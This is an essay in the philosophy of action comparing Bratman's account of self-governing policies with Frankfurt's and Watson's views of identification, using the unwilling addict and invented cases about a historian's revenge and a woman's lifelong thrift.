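# Self-governing policies and caring: two accounts of what makes an agent's actions its own

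## Which attitudes speak for the agent, and what a plan is

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him. The same question applies to motives. People accept some of their motives as their own and would gladly be rid of others, but the difference is hard to explain. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, explains it in terms of intentions, plans and policies. Harry Frankfurt (in his later work), David Shoemaker, Agnieszka Jaworska, Bennett Helm and Jeffrey Seidman explain it in various ways by what a person cares about.

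The standard case is the unwilling addict, whom Frankfurt introduced in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson, ed., *Free Will*, 1982). The man hates his addiction and wants not to take the drug. He tries everything he thinks might free him, but every time the craving wins and he takes it. Both desires are his in the sense that they occur in him, and whichever wins, he does something he wants to do. (Here and throughout, a desire is any state that inclines an agent towards something, whether or not he accepts its influence.) Yet people understand him if he says that the force driving him to the drug is not his own and that he takes it against his will.

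Frankfurt later compared such cases with events in the body. A spasm in a man's arm is a movement of his arm, but he does not make it. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, distinguishes two interests behind this comparison. One is moral and concerns which attitudes and acts a person deserves credit or blame for. The other is the person's own concern with what makes a desire fully his, part of who he is. The two can lead to different answers, and this section concerns the second. The craving lacks what Bratman calls *agential authority*. As Stone reports the idea in his review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, an attitude with this authority speaks for the agent, so when it guides him, he guides himself.

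### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt's early answer uses only desires, arranged in levels. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from it. A person's *will*, in Frankfurt's usage, is the first-order desire that moves him to act, or would move him if he acted. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire.

A person can have a second-order desire without taking sides among his desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to want the drug so that he can know what a craving is like. The doctor doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. A person has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition* when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him. The unwilling addict, for example, wants his desire to refrain to be his will. Frankfurt holds that by forming this volition, the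 addict identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving. Identification means accepting a motive as one's own, and its opposite is alienation.

Frankfurt then describes another addict, with the same physiology and craving, who has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt calls such an agent a *wanton*. The wanton addict may also want to refrain, so he too may have conflicting desires, and he may think long and cleverly about how to get the drug. But it never occurs to him to ask which of his desires should move him, so he has no stake in the conflict and neither wins nor loses, whichever desire he acts on.

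There is also a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. He can't resist the craving any more than the unwilling addict can. Frankfurt concludes that this man's will is outside his control but that he has nonetheless made it his own. This matters because it rules out the most obvious answer to the puzzle, that a motive is alien when a person can't resist it.

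### One more contender

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised the objection that every later account has had to meet. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Watson suggested that a person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too.

The addict has a craving and a desire to refrain. On Frankfurt's account, the desire to refrain speaks for him because he has a second-order volition in its favour. But suppose part of him also admires the addict's life, so that he has another second-order volition in favour of the craving. To settle which volition speaks for him by the same method, he needs a third-order desire, and the same question arises about that desire. If the series never ends, no desire in it acquires authority, and if it does end, only its position distinguishes the desire at the top from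 the craving at the bottom.

Frankfurt anticipated this series of higher-order desires. He granted that it has no theoretical limit, and that a person who kept refusing to identify with any desire until he had formed a higher one would destroy himself. But he argued that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. For example, someone might want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want that, he can properly answer that the question does not arise, because he has committed himself decisively. Frankfurt says this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

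Watson thought this failed on either reading of "decisive." If it just means that the person declines to form any higher-level desire, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If it means something more, then decisiveness explains which desires speak for the person, and the levels are unnecessary. A person could commit himself decisively to a course of action without forming any desire about his desires. Watson thought people usually do this. They ask which course is most worth taking, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they would like to prevail.

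Watson is right that a desire gets no authority from its height in the hierarchy alone. His objection does not show that second-order desires play no role, and in his 1982 introduction he allowed that they form an important part of the ordinary idea of freedom. But anyone who wants to keep a hierarchy has to put something other than desires at the upper level.

Watson's own proposal, which goes back to Plato, distinguishes wanting something from judging it good. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath; a squash player, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's *standpoint* consists of the principles and ends that he would, in a cool and honest moment, say define a good and defensible life. He can disown some of these only on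 the basis of others that he keeps, and if he disowned them all at once he would have no standpoint left. So Watson, unlike Frankfurt, can explain why the questioning stops where it does.

His view still faces a problem about where standpoints come from. He objected to Frankfurt that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom their rulers have conditioned from birth, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He conceded in a footnote that the same objection applies to his own essay.

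In that introduction, Watson wrote that higher-order motivation rules out wantonness only if the person also *cares* about that motivation. Frankfurt had used the same word in 1971, when he wrote that the wanton's essential characteristic is that he does not care about his will, but his official definition mentioned only desires and their orders. The caring theorists can be read as asking what the omitted word means.

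### No little person in the head

One tempting way to stop the regress is to say that the addict himself takes sides. His desires conflict, and he steps in and backs one of them.

This fails as an explanation, although it is what everyone would say in ordinary life, because it puts a second agent inside the first. The inner agent has some motive for backing the desire to refrain, and we can ask whether that motive is really his, so the puzzle about the addict recurs for the inner agent.

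In 1992 David Velleman gave the problem its best-known formulation, "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He was addressing what philosophers call the standard story of action, in which a desire and a belief together cause a bodily movement. The unwilling addict shows what this story can leave out. His desire for the drug and his belief that it is in the drawer together cause him to open the drawer. This meets the standard story's conditions, but the man is a bystander to what happens. Velleman wanted an account in which some part of the agent's psychology plays the agent's role, without concluding that agents are a special kind of cause over and above events in their minds.

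Bratman accepts that constraint. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he asked for a theory of human agency that would make clear how that agency relates to the possibility that people are wholly part of a causal order of events. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he describes self-governance as guidance of thought and action by the agent's standpoint, provided the standpoint is coherent enough to amount to a clear place where the agent stands. He says this account needs no irreducible appeal to a little person "pulling the strings".

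Some philosophers would reject the constraint. Jennifer Hornsby, who discusses Velleman's problem in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks the standard story itself is mistaken. On her view, we should try to understand the agent's place in the world she lives in, rather than look for her among the workings of the mind. If Hornsby is right, Bratman and most of the caring theorists are answering a badly posed question. They would presumably reply that the addict's complaint makes sense whatever one's view of causation, and that something about his psychology must make it true.

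So an account in Bratman's style needs an attitude that is more than one more competitor among the agent's attitudes, and that gets its authority from what it does in the agent's mental life. Bratman already had a candidate from work he had done for other reasons.

### Intentions as parts of plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman asked what it is to intend now to do something later. He took intention to be a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs, and tried to define it by its function. Philosophers had usually started with action already under way. When a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. On this approach, his intention seems to consist in his movement standing in the right relation to that desire and belief. Applied to the future, the approach makes an intention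 to fly home on Sunday some combination of wanting to fly home and having beliefs about doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers of action now widely agree that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs, and it cites Bratman's book above all.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding only when the time comes to act. Deliberation takes time and effort, and both are often in short supply at the moment of action, so it helps to have settled things beforehand. People also need to coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times.

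Bratman's working example is his own trip home. He is staying at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention settles whether to go, and it belongs to a larger plan that is still partial. His spouse plans to meet him when he lands, but he hasn't yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to reach the airport.

The plan therefore raises the problem of how to get there. An afternoon limousine would work, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, and taking the limousine would make that impossible. Bratman calls this option *inadmissible*. The agent's existing plans exclude it before any weighing begins, so he does not compare the comfort of the car with the pleasure of his friend's company. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and only at this stage do his desires and beliefs play their familiar role, as he weighs speed and convenience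 against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, then when he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one without needing a fresh decision.

He might enjoy the limousine most, but however strong that desire is, it does not count in his deliberation unless he reopens the plan to meet his friend. An intention thus determines which options he weighs in the first place, which a desire doesn't do merely by being strong.

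Three norms go with this role, and Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, still treats them as the basic norms of plan rationality.

- *Consistency.* An agent's plans, taken together, must fit with one another and with his beliefs, so that he could carry them all out if the world is as he thinks it is.
- *Means-end coherence.* He must fill in his plans with means and preliminary steps, at least as far as he believes is now necessary for doing what he plans. On Sunday morning Bratman may leave the choice between cab and bus open. If he must leave at six and by then has settled on no way of getting to the airport, something has gone wrong.
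- *Stability.* He must not keep reopening what he has settled. Leaving a prior intention alone is the default.

None of these applies to desires. Bratman can rationally want both to take the limousine and to see his friend while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. He can want for thirty years to live by the sea without taking a step towards it; as Stone remarks, a person can dream. But if he *intends* to live there, he should give some thought to how. Preferences also differ from intentions, since he may prefer the cab to the bus without having decided to take the cab.

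### How firmly to hold a plan

Stability is the least obvious of the norms, and the later argument depends heavily on it. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives the agent's judgement based on his current beliefs and has no special authority over him once those beliefs change. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the fact that reconsidering takes time and that intentions become connected to other plans, so reconsidering one often means reconsidering several.

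His example is a man who has decided on the theatre over a piano concert and learns, as he arrives, that a string quartet is also playing that night. Let *b* be what he would gain by switching, and *c* what he would lose by reconsidering, including the effort of any replanning. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change his mind and *b* is greater than *c*. His earlier decision therefore affects what it is reasonable for him to do. When *b* is positive but smaller than *c*, he does well to see the play, even though a man at the same door with the same tastes but no prior plan would reasonably have chosen the quartet.

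Nobody can work out *b* and *c* every time without using up the effort he hoped to save, so people mostly rely on habits that govern when they reconsider. Bratman judges these habits by their long-run effect on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires, and he judges whether someone was reasonable in a particular case by the habit they followed. A good habit will sometimes lead someone to miss a worthwhile change of plan, but on this view it was still reasonable not to reconsider. Some news requires reconsideration whatever the person's habits. If Bratman learns that he can't fly on Sunday, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend what he believes he cannot do.

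*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges the order of events in this account. It attributes to Bratman the claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it switches the agent from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. It uses reinforcement learning, a computational approach in cognitive science on which agents make choices and observe the outcomes, to question both claims. Bratman can accept some of this, since he never held that a settled question stays closed whatever happens. But he must hold that some questions stay closed for a while as the agent works out others. For example, a traveller who reconsidered his Sunday flight after every small disappointment could hardly tell his spouse when to be at the airport.

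Bratman and Stone also disagree about why the norms bind anyone in a particular case. Bratman first defended the norms on pragmatic grounds, since people who follow them generally get more of what they want. By 2017 he thought this defence needed a supplement, and he argued that the norms also track conditions of self-governance. An agent whose intentions conflict has, to that extent, no clear standpoint. Stone thinks no further justification is needed, because coherence is part of what intentions are for, much as providing a surface to sleep on is part of what beds are for. If someone announces that he intends to become a lawyer, knows that this requires law school and has no intention of going, we would wonder whether he was joking. Stone does not dispute the link between coherence and having a standpoint, which is what matters for the addict.

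### Two answers and two questions

The planning theory does not by itself explain which attitudes speak for the agent, because even an unwilling addict can plan. He intends to meet his dealer at six, so he draws out cash at five and puts off a friend who wanted to see him. His plans are consistent, fit his means to his end, and may be stable. Frankfurt's wanton could plan this way too. An intention can be as alien to a person as a craving, so being an intention is not enough to give it authority.

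The theory does offer an attitude that differs in kind from the desires it regulates. Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire competing with the others. Bratman's intention to meet his friend settled that he would not weigh the limousine's comforts, so it did not compete with them. Someone might build on this by looking for intentions about the weighing itself.

Bratman holds that a motive speaks for the agent when its influence accords with the agent's *self-governing policies*, which are higher-order policies about which considerations to treat as reasons in deliberation and how much weight to give them. On the rival account, a motive speaks for the agent when it comes from what the agent *cares* about. Caring is a lasting attitude that makes something important to the agent.

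These answers may address different questions. One is what has authority for a person now, as he stands in front of the drawer. The other is what makes his life over months and years the life of a single agent who begins things and carries them through. Bratman distinguishes governing oneself at a time from governing oneself over time, and he holds that the latter takes more than a string of well-governed moments. A man might fully endorse what he is doing each day and drop it every evening for something else. The addict may have organised ten years around a drug that he never wanted to want.

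## Self-governing policies and the argument for their authority

Bratman proposes that the intention about the weighing itself is a kind of policy. A policy is an intention with general content. For example, someone has a policy if he intends to take the stairs whenever he is going up fewer than four floors, rather than just this morning. Like any intention in the planning theory, a policy resists reconsideration and has to fit with the agent's other plans. A *self-governing policy* is a policy about reasons and their weights in the agent's own deliberation.

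Many policies of this kind have no agential authority. A person might have one that never affects what he does, one he adopted for money, or two that conflict. In a series of papers collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman added conditions to exclude such cases. Millgram combines these conditions into a single definition in *Segmented Agency* (2013).

### Six conditions

The policy has to assign considerations a role in deliberation. Millgram illustrates this with a recruitment committee that agrees to give an applicant's field a lot of weight, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore applicants' rank, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Individuals have policies like this too. A woman looking for work might let distance from her parents count heavily and compare salaries only when two jobs are otherwise equal.

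The policy must also be *effective*: it must be why the person deliberates as they do. Suppose a judge has resolved to give no weight to defendants' manners, and every defendant so far has been equally rude. Her reasoning fits her resolution, but only by luck. The resolution is effective if it would also keep her from favouring a polite defendant.

An effective policy can have a different function from the one it appears to have. Millgram describes a writer whose policy is not to start until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The policy's real function is procrastination, but procrastination isn't part of its content. A policy is *transparent* when its content captures its function. An agent doesn't need to have a transparent policy consciously in mind whenever it guides him.

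The policy must also be *reflexive*, meaning that it endorses its own effectiveness. A department's policy of deciding procedural questions by consensus is reflexive only if there is also a consensus in favour of deciding them that way. Bratman requires reflexivity to avoid the regress that threatened Frankfurt's account. A person asked whether he accepts being guided by the policy can cite the policy itself, so he needs no higher policy. Reflexivity alone would establish little, since even a compulsive rule about hand-washing could endorse itself.

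The person must not hold the policy merely because holding it is useful. If an uncle pays his nephew to treat the family's honour as a weighty reason, and the nephew manages to do it, the policy shows only that he wanted the money. Millgram sees a difficulty here, because Bratman uses policies to settle what value judgements leave open, much as a driver going up to San Francisco has to pick Highway 101 or Highway 280 though neither is better. So people seem to adopt policies because it is useful to have some policy or other, and Millgram suspects that living by policies adopted this way is a sort of play-acting. Bratman can at least distinguish the driver from the nephew. The driver needs to settle on a road, and either would do, but his resulting plan is about roads, while the nephew is interested in the payment he gets for having the attitude.

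Finally, the person must be *satisfied* with the policy. Frankfurt, who introduced the word, meant an absence of restlessness or resistance. Bratman means that none of the person's other self-governing policies conflicts with this one. A passing wish to be rid of the policy doesn't count against it, because that wish has no more authority than the whims the policy regulates. Millgram would also exclude policies that undercut each other without conflicting. Suppose a man has a policy of ignoring gossip and buying from local firms, and a second policy of buying from local firms that he picked up from gossip. Both lead him to the same shops, but the first undercuts the second by rejecting its source.

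Satisfaction is the condition people are most likely to fail. Millgram points out that children copy their policies from parents, television and friends, and these policies conflict. An adult seems to need a standpoint of his own to resolve the conflicts, but on this account he can acquire one only through policies that already meet the conditions. If he can't resolve the conflicts, few of his policies will ever meet the conditions. Millgram therefore thinks the account is either circular or nearly irrelevant to actual people.

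I don't think the dilemma is quite so sharp. Satisfaction applies to one policy at a time, so a man's confusion about money doesn't affect his policies about friendship. And the sorting need not be self-governed. A policy may drop out in adolescence because it keeps interfering with the others, and those that remain may be coherent enough to count as where he stands. But Millgram is right that on this account people acquire their authority late and piecemeal. He also raises a worry from the Romantics, who thought that people could not mature unless their attitudes conflicted and corrected one another. This seems less serious, since a person who is satisfied with a policy at thirty may well have attitudes that conflict with it at forty.

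### Revenge on a colleague

An invented example shows what such a policy does. Ruth, a historian, finds a serious error in an article by a colleague who once wrote a contemptuous review of her book. She can expose the error at a conference or write to him privately. Exposing it would give her revenge, which scores 6, and correct the record, which scores 3. Writing to him would also correct the record, for the same 3, and would be collegial, which scores 4. If Ruth simply adds up the scores, exposing the error gets 9 and writing to him gets 7.

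Now suppose she has a self-governing policy about how much revenge should count. Let *w* be the weight she gives it, and let everything else have a weight of 1. Exposure then scores 6*w* + 3, and the letter still scores 7. If her policy is to give revenge no weight, *w* is 0, exposure scores 3, and she writes the letter. Her desire for revenge no longer counts in favour of anything, though it is as strong as before and she may feel it the whole time she is writing.

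She could also have a milder policy. The two options tie when *w* is two-thirds, so she chooses the letter at any lower weight.

We can put Frankfurt's early account in the same terms, though this is a little unfair, since he did not think of volitions as items in a sum. Suppose Ruth has no policy but does have a second-order desire not to be moved by revenge, and that this adds 3 to the letter's score. The letter now wins 10 to 9. But if the colleague insults her at breakfast and the score for revenge rises to 8, exposure wins 11 to 10.

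| Ruth's state of mind | Expose him in public | Write privately |
|---|---|---|
| No policy, revenge at 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Second-order desire worth 3, revenge at 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Second-order desire worth 3, revenge at 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Policy of giving revenge no weight, revenge at 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Policy of giving revenge no weight, revenge at 8 | 3 | 7 |

The second and third rows illustrate Watson's complaint that a second-order desire is one more desire competing with the others. In the last two rows, the strength of the desire makes no difference. Ruth might still conclude that she should write the letter and then stand up at the conference anyway. The policy would then have shaped her deliberation but not controlled what she did, and she would not have governed herself.

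Some policies cannot be expressed as weights. Suppose Ruth ranks accuracy absolutely above collegiality, so that she considers collegiality only when two options are equally accurate. Here both options score 3 for accuracy, so collegiality decides and she writes the letter. But if exposing the error would correct the record even slightly better, she would have to expose it, however much ill feeling that caused. No finite weight has this effect. If she multiplied accuracy by 100, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy would be worth 1 point, and the 4 points for collegiality would outweigh it. With a larger multiplier, the same would happen for a smaller gain. Millgram notes that Bratman acknowledges such rankings but nearly always writes in terms of weights.

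### Identification, valuing and self-governed action

Bratman uses these policies to explain identification, valuing and self-governed action. A person *identifies* with a desire when she has a policy that meets the six conditions and gives the desire a role in her practical reasoning, normally that of setting an end. Ruth doesn't identify with her desire for revenge, because her policy excludes it from that role. A person *values* something when she wants it and has a policy of treating that want as a justifying consideration. So Ruth wants revenge without valuing it, and she values being a good colleague. A person's action is *self-governed* when she acts on deliberation that such policies govern.

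Self-governing policies also account for the unwilling addict who plans carefully. His plans give his craving a large part in his life, but he has a self-governing policy against treating it as a reason for action. Frankfurt's willing addict has a policy in favour of treating his craving as a reason. The wanton addict may plan cleverly, but he has no self-governing policy about his craving.

Bratman's account of valuing fills a gap in Watson's view that a person's standpoint comes from what he judges good, since such judgements often fail to settle what someone stands for. Bratman's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a young Frenchman during the war choosing between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man may see great value in both and have no basis for ranking them. If he comes to value the Free French more, on Bratman's account he has a policy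 of giving their needs more weight when he deliberates. He can do this wholeheartedly without deciding that his mother matters less.

The case is harder when valuing goes against a judgement of what is good instead of going beyond it. A review of *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children is worth more than that of her own child, but who still values her own child's welfare more. Most people think she is perfectly rational. Bratman can say that she has a policy of giving her own child more weight. The reviewer asks why this policy isn't irrational, given her belief about the children's welfare.

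I think Bratman needs a further claim here. He could say that an impartial judgement about whose welfare is worth more doesn't settle how much weight a particular parent ought to give each person's welfare. That seems true, but it is a claim about value and reasons, and it doesn't follow from the definition of a policy. Without some such claim, the account explains how the parent's valuing works but not why she is entitled to it.

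### From identity over time to authority

The definitions so far don't explain why a policy that meets the six conditions represents the agent's own standpoint. Bratman answers with a three-premise argument based on what makes someone the same person over time.

1. A person's identity over time consists partly in psychological connections between her attitudes at different times.
2. Intentions and policies create such connections, because they refer to her earlier and later attitudes.
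3. What helps to constitute the persisting agent can speak for her.

If these claims are true, self-governing policies can speak for the agent. The policies are especially general and long-lasting intentions about what she is to count as a reason.

The premise about identity comes from John Locke, who explained personal identity by consciousness and memory. On his view, a woman of sixty is the same person who sat a school examination if she can remember sitting it as something she did. Later philosophers in this tradition added other psychological ties. Intentions are an obvious candidate, because a person's present decisions shape what she does later.

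The argument depends on a distinction between continuity and connectedness. A man who has believed since school that whales are mammals has a *continuous* belief, which has lasted for decades but isn't about his earlier or later states of mind. Two attitudes are *connected* when their roles require reference across time to the same person. A memory of an examination refers back to the woman who took it. An intention to sail in June refers ahead to the same person's carrying it out, and when June comes she understands herself as doing what she had planned. Derek Parfit used "continuity" differently, to mean overlapping chains of connections. As the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, Bratman makes connectedness central because beliefs and desires can be just as continuous as intentions.

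Suppose Ruth formed her policy in the spring after the bad review appeared. Because of that policy, on Monday she sets revenge aside and decides to write the letter, and because of Monday's decision, she posts it on Tuesday. Millgram compares self-governing policies in this role to a spine that runs through a person's agency over time. They can play this role only if they stay reasonably consistent with each other, so *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* (De Mello Ribeiro, 2022) includes rational demands of consistency in what sustains temporally extended agency on Bratman's account.

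### Whether the argument needs Locke

Many philosophers reject the premise about identity. Eric Olson, for example, has argued against psychological accounts of personal identity. He thinks people are animals, so a man in a permanent coma still exists, although his plans and memories are gone. Franklin, in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* (2016), thinks it risky to rest one controversial theory on another, though he grants the psychological account for the sake of argument.

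The theory also faces a charge of circularity. Ruth's intention to post the letter is an intention that *she* post it, so it already concerns the same person on Monday and Tuesday. If her being the same person consists partly in such intentions, the theory seems to use identity to explain identity. *Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005) develops two arguments of this kind against theories in Locke's tradition, but leaves open whether they succeed, because that depends on whether circularity is always a fault in a philosophical theory.

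Bratman may not need a full theory of identity, however. When he first set out this approach in 2000, he started from the claim that adult human beings reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting agents who begin, develop and finish projects. An animalist can accept all of this. She can say that Ruth is an animal whose plans and policies help to organise her activity into that of a single agent over time. By 2017, Bratman was describing the connections that plans create as "in the spirit of" Lockean models, which is a fairly loose commitment to them.

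Relaxing it weakens the argument. The claim that a policy partly constitutes *Ruth* sounds significant. If the policy only helps to organise her activity, we need more explanation of why that gives it authority, since a good diary would also help to organise her activity.

### Franklin's challenge

Franklin objects to the move from identity over time to identification at a time. He takes Bratman to hold that an agent is identified with any attitude that grounds Lockean ties. The unwilling addict seems to be a counterexample. Franklin grants that some desires create no such ties, such as a desire that it rain tomorrow, which is about the weather. But the addict's desire to inhale cocaine concerns what he himself will do, and part of what makes it a desire is its tendency to bring that about. So it ties together his earlier and later states of mind, even though he is alienated from it.

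One might reply that the authority belongs to the addict's whole mental life, of which the craving is only a part. Franklin answers that it is unclear what it would mean for a whole structure to speak for someone. In any case, Bratman's account gives authority to particular attitudes rather than to the whole.

Bratman might instead deny that cravings create the right sort of connection. The addict's craving at noon leads him to take the drug at six, but he doesn't understand taking it as *carrying out* the craving, whereas Ruth understands posting her letter as carrying out her decision. This difference is real, but it doesn't help much, because the addict's plans have the cross-reference that his cravings lack. He goes to the bank at five as part of his plan to meet the dealer at six. If grounding Lockean ties were enough for authority, those plans would have it.

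I think Franklin is right that grounding Lockean ties is not enough for authority. This refutes Bratman only if he needs it to be enough, and Millgram's report of the reasoning suggests he doesn't. On that report, self-governing policies speak for a person for two reasons together: they largely constitute her as someone who persists over time, and their function is to endorse or disavow reasons for action. The addict's plan to go to the bank lacks the second feature, because it organises his time without settling what counts as a reason. A second-order desire favours some of his motives over others, but it can lack the first feature because it needn't organise anything over time.

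Bratman replied to Franklin in 2017, partly by expanding a short answer he had given earlier to R. Jay Wallace, who had written on whether policies could amount to a person's "real self". He also referred to his remarks on method in *Structures of Agency*. Method matters because Bratman was building a model of self-governance, and he can use Lockean ties as one part of it without claiming that every Lockean tie brings authority.

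This answers the addict example, but it doesn't quite establish the third premise, that what helps constitute the persisting agent can speak for her. Millgram objects to the step from "this policy holds me together" to "this policy speaks for me", which he calls Bratman's "Master Move". He complains that Bratman introduces it with phrases like "this suggests the conjecture" and never argues for it. Many things hold something together without speaking for it. A cover holds a book together, and a police force may hold a state together, but the state's official position is not whatever the police endorse.

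Millgram also offers a counterexample. He imagines spending summer afternoons, year after year, planning how he would give away a fortune. If he were rich, he would treat the chance to attach an embarrassing title to a professorship as a weighty reason to donate. This policy concerns reasons, he has held it for years, none of his other policies conflicts with it, and if he ever got the money he would probably act on it out of inertia. Still, the policy is a daydream and doesn't speak for him.

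I doubt that the daydream meets all six conditions. Millgram himself defines a transparent policy as one whose content captures its function, but this policy's function is to entertain him on summer afternoons, and its content is about donations. I also doubt that it is effective, since he has never used it in deliberation and only supposes that he would. The books and the police forces are more troublesome, because they show that, in general, one thing can constitute another without speaking for it.

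I think Bratman's premise is most defensible when compared with the alternatives. An attitude that speaks for Ruth must favour some of her motives over others without being just another motive. A self-governing policy does this, and it has a place in her life that a passing second-order desire lacks. That makes it a good candidate, but it doesn't prove that the policy speaks for her. Millgram adds that we can't tell whether ownership should depend on personal identity at all until we know what the distinction between "really mine" and "merely mine" is for. One of its uses is to excuse people, as when someone apologises for a rude remark by blaming the drink. A subtle arrangement of policies in someone's mind would be nearly useless for that purpose, because nobody else could check it.

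### The Authority Problem

A person might feel alienated from one of her self-governing policies even if such policies have a special place in her life. Critics of hierarchical accounts have turned this possibility into a dilemma called the *Authority Problem*. It arises for any attitude that a theory puts at the top of its hierarchy, if a person could be alienated from that attitude. If she must identify with the attitude before it can represent her standpoint, the theory needs a further attitude above it, and the regress begins again. If she need not, it is hard to see why she must identify with a craving but not with this attitude.

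Hannah, for example, grew up over a shop that was always close to bankruptcy. At twelve she adopted a policy of treating any spending on herself as needing a very strong justification, and the policy has organised her life for forty years. She is now well off, but when she shops for shoes, the policy feels to her like her father controlling her money. It has contributed to her identity over time, but she would hardly say that it speaks for her.

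Bratman answers that an attitude with authority need only be one that the agent, as she is, doesn't disown, whereas Velleman looked for a motive that an agent can't disown. Bratman's reflexivity and satisfaction conditions explain what not disowning an attitude involves, and they require no further attitude at a higher level. On this view the second half of the dilemma isn't arbitrary either, because policies play a different role in a person's life than cravings do.

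Whether Hannah's policy keeps its authority depends on where her discomfort comes from, and Bratman gets both possible cases right. If she is just irritable because the shoes are expensive, the policy keeps its authority. If she has come to treat her own comfort as a perfectly good reason, she has two conflicting policies, so she isn't satisfied with the old one and it has lost its authority.

But Hannah may also feel constantly oppressed by the policy without having a rival policy. She goes on buying cheap shoes and hating it. Her case can still meet all six conditions, and Bratman then has to say that she identifies with her thrift. He can argue that her distress has no more authority than any other feeling to settle where she stands. Yet her complaint is very close to the unwilling addict's, which the theory was meant to explain. I think this is the most serious difficulty for the account,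 and I can see why someone might prefer to ask what Hannah cares about.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith, in *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own*, raise two other problems for the view that a desire is a person's own when she has ratified it at a higher level. They argue that an account of owned desires should extend to beliefs, and that this one does not. Ruth's belief that the article contains an error is fully hers, and it would be odd to say this depends on a policy about her beliefs. They also distinguish the desires that happen to be a person's own from those she would need to have to be autonomous. A woman whose upbringing taught her to defer to her husband may have a settled policy of giving his wishes great weight. Her desire to please him could then meet all of Bratman's conditions, and people would still disagree about whether she governs herself.

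### Reasoning that never mentions the desire

Another doubt is whether Ruth's policy applies to the way she actually thinks. Watson pointed out that people usually reason about what they want, not about their wanting it. Ruth could reason, "I want revenge, exposing him would get me revenge, so I'll expose him." But she would more likely think, "He deserves to be paid back, exposing him would pay him back, so I'll expose him," which doesn't mention any desire.

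Bratman claims that a policy against treating the desire for revenge as a reason rules out both pieces of reasoning. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is suspicious of this. In one piece of reasoning, Ruth considers a fact about what she wants, and in the other she considers a supposed fact about what would be justified. Even if she believes the supposed fact only because she wants revenge, she is not considering the desire itself. Why, then, should a policy of giving the desire no weight affect that reasoning?

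The obvious repair is to make the policy about the consideration itself, so that Ruth has a policy of not treating the fact that an action pays him back as a reason to do it. This handles the second piece of reasoning well. But the policy is then no longer about her desires, and Bratman defines identification and valuing in terms of policies about desires. He would have to explain how a policy about payback settles whether she identifies with wanting payback.

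I prefer a different repair, which keeps the policy about the desire but directs it at the desire's influence. A judge who resolves not to be influenced by friendship has resolved to do more than avoid the thought "he is my friend". If she thinks that the defendant has an honest face, and this seems relevant because of the friendship, her resolution applies to that thought too. Similarly, Ruth can have a policy against letting her desire for revenge move her through reasoning that treats revenge as justified, whether or not that reasoning mentions the desire. This makes Bratman's claim about both pieces of reasoning defensible.

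It also makes the policy harder to carry out. Ruth has to notice that "he deserves it" comes from her resentment, and people are often bad at noticing such things. If she fails to notice, her policy isn't effective on that occasion, and she governs herself less than she thinks she does. This seems the right result, though it means self-government depends on a fair amount of self-knowledge.

Bratman wants a single structure to explain how people reflect on their motives, how they govern themselves when they aren't reflecting, valuing, and autonomy. The reviewer suspects that it takes several different structures to explain these things, and that much of the strain in the book comes from assuming there is just one.

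### One model among others

That suggestion is less of a problem for Bratman than it would be for most philosophers of action. They usually offer a theory of what agency is, which anything must fit to count as an agent. Bratman offers a model that is supposed to be sufficient for self-governance, and he leaves open the possibility that other psychological structures are sufficient too.

In his 2000 paper, Bratman himself names one alternative, attitudes he calls *quasi-policies*, which aren't intentions but play a similar role. Franklin gives Bratman's example of an ideal of citizenship. A man with this ideal gives weight to desires that promote it, such as a desire to vote or to help at the library, and discounts those that go against it. He need not have formed any intention about how to treat those desires. So if he spends election day in bed, he falls short of his ideal, but he isn't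 inconsistent in the strong way he would be if he had intended to count voting as a weighty reason and then ignored it. Quasi-policies can speak for him because they too have a special relation to his agency over time. Millgram remarks that Bratman doesn't tell us much about how they work.

Ideals give Bratman more to say about Hannah. If she has an ideal of a generous and easy life, it may conflict with her thrift just as a rival policy would. In that case she isn't satisfied with her thrift, even though she has never formed a policy against it. Hannah remains a problem for Bratman only if she has neither a rival policy nor a rival ideal.

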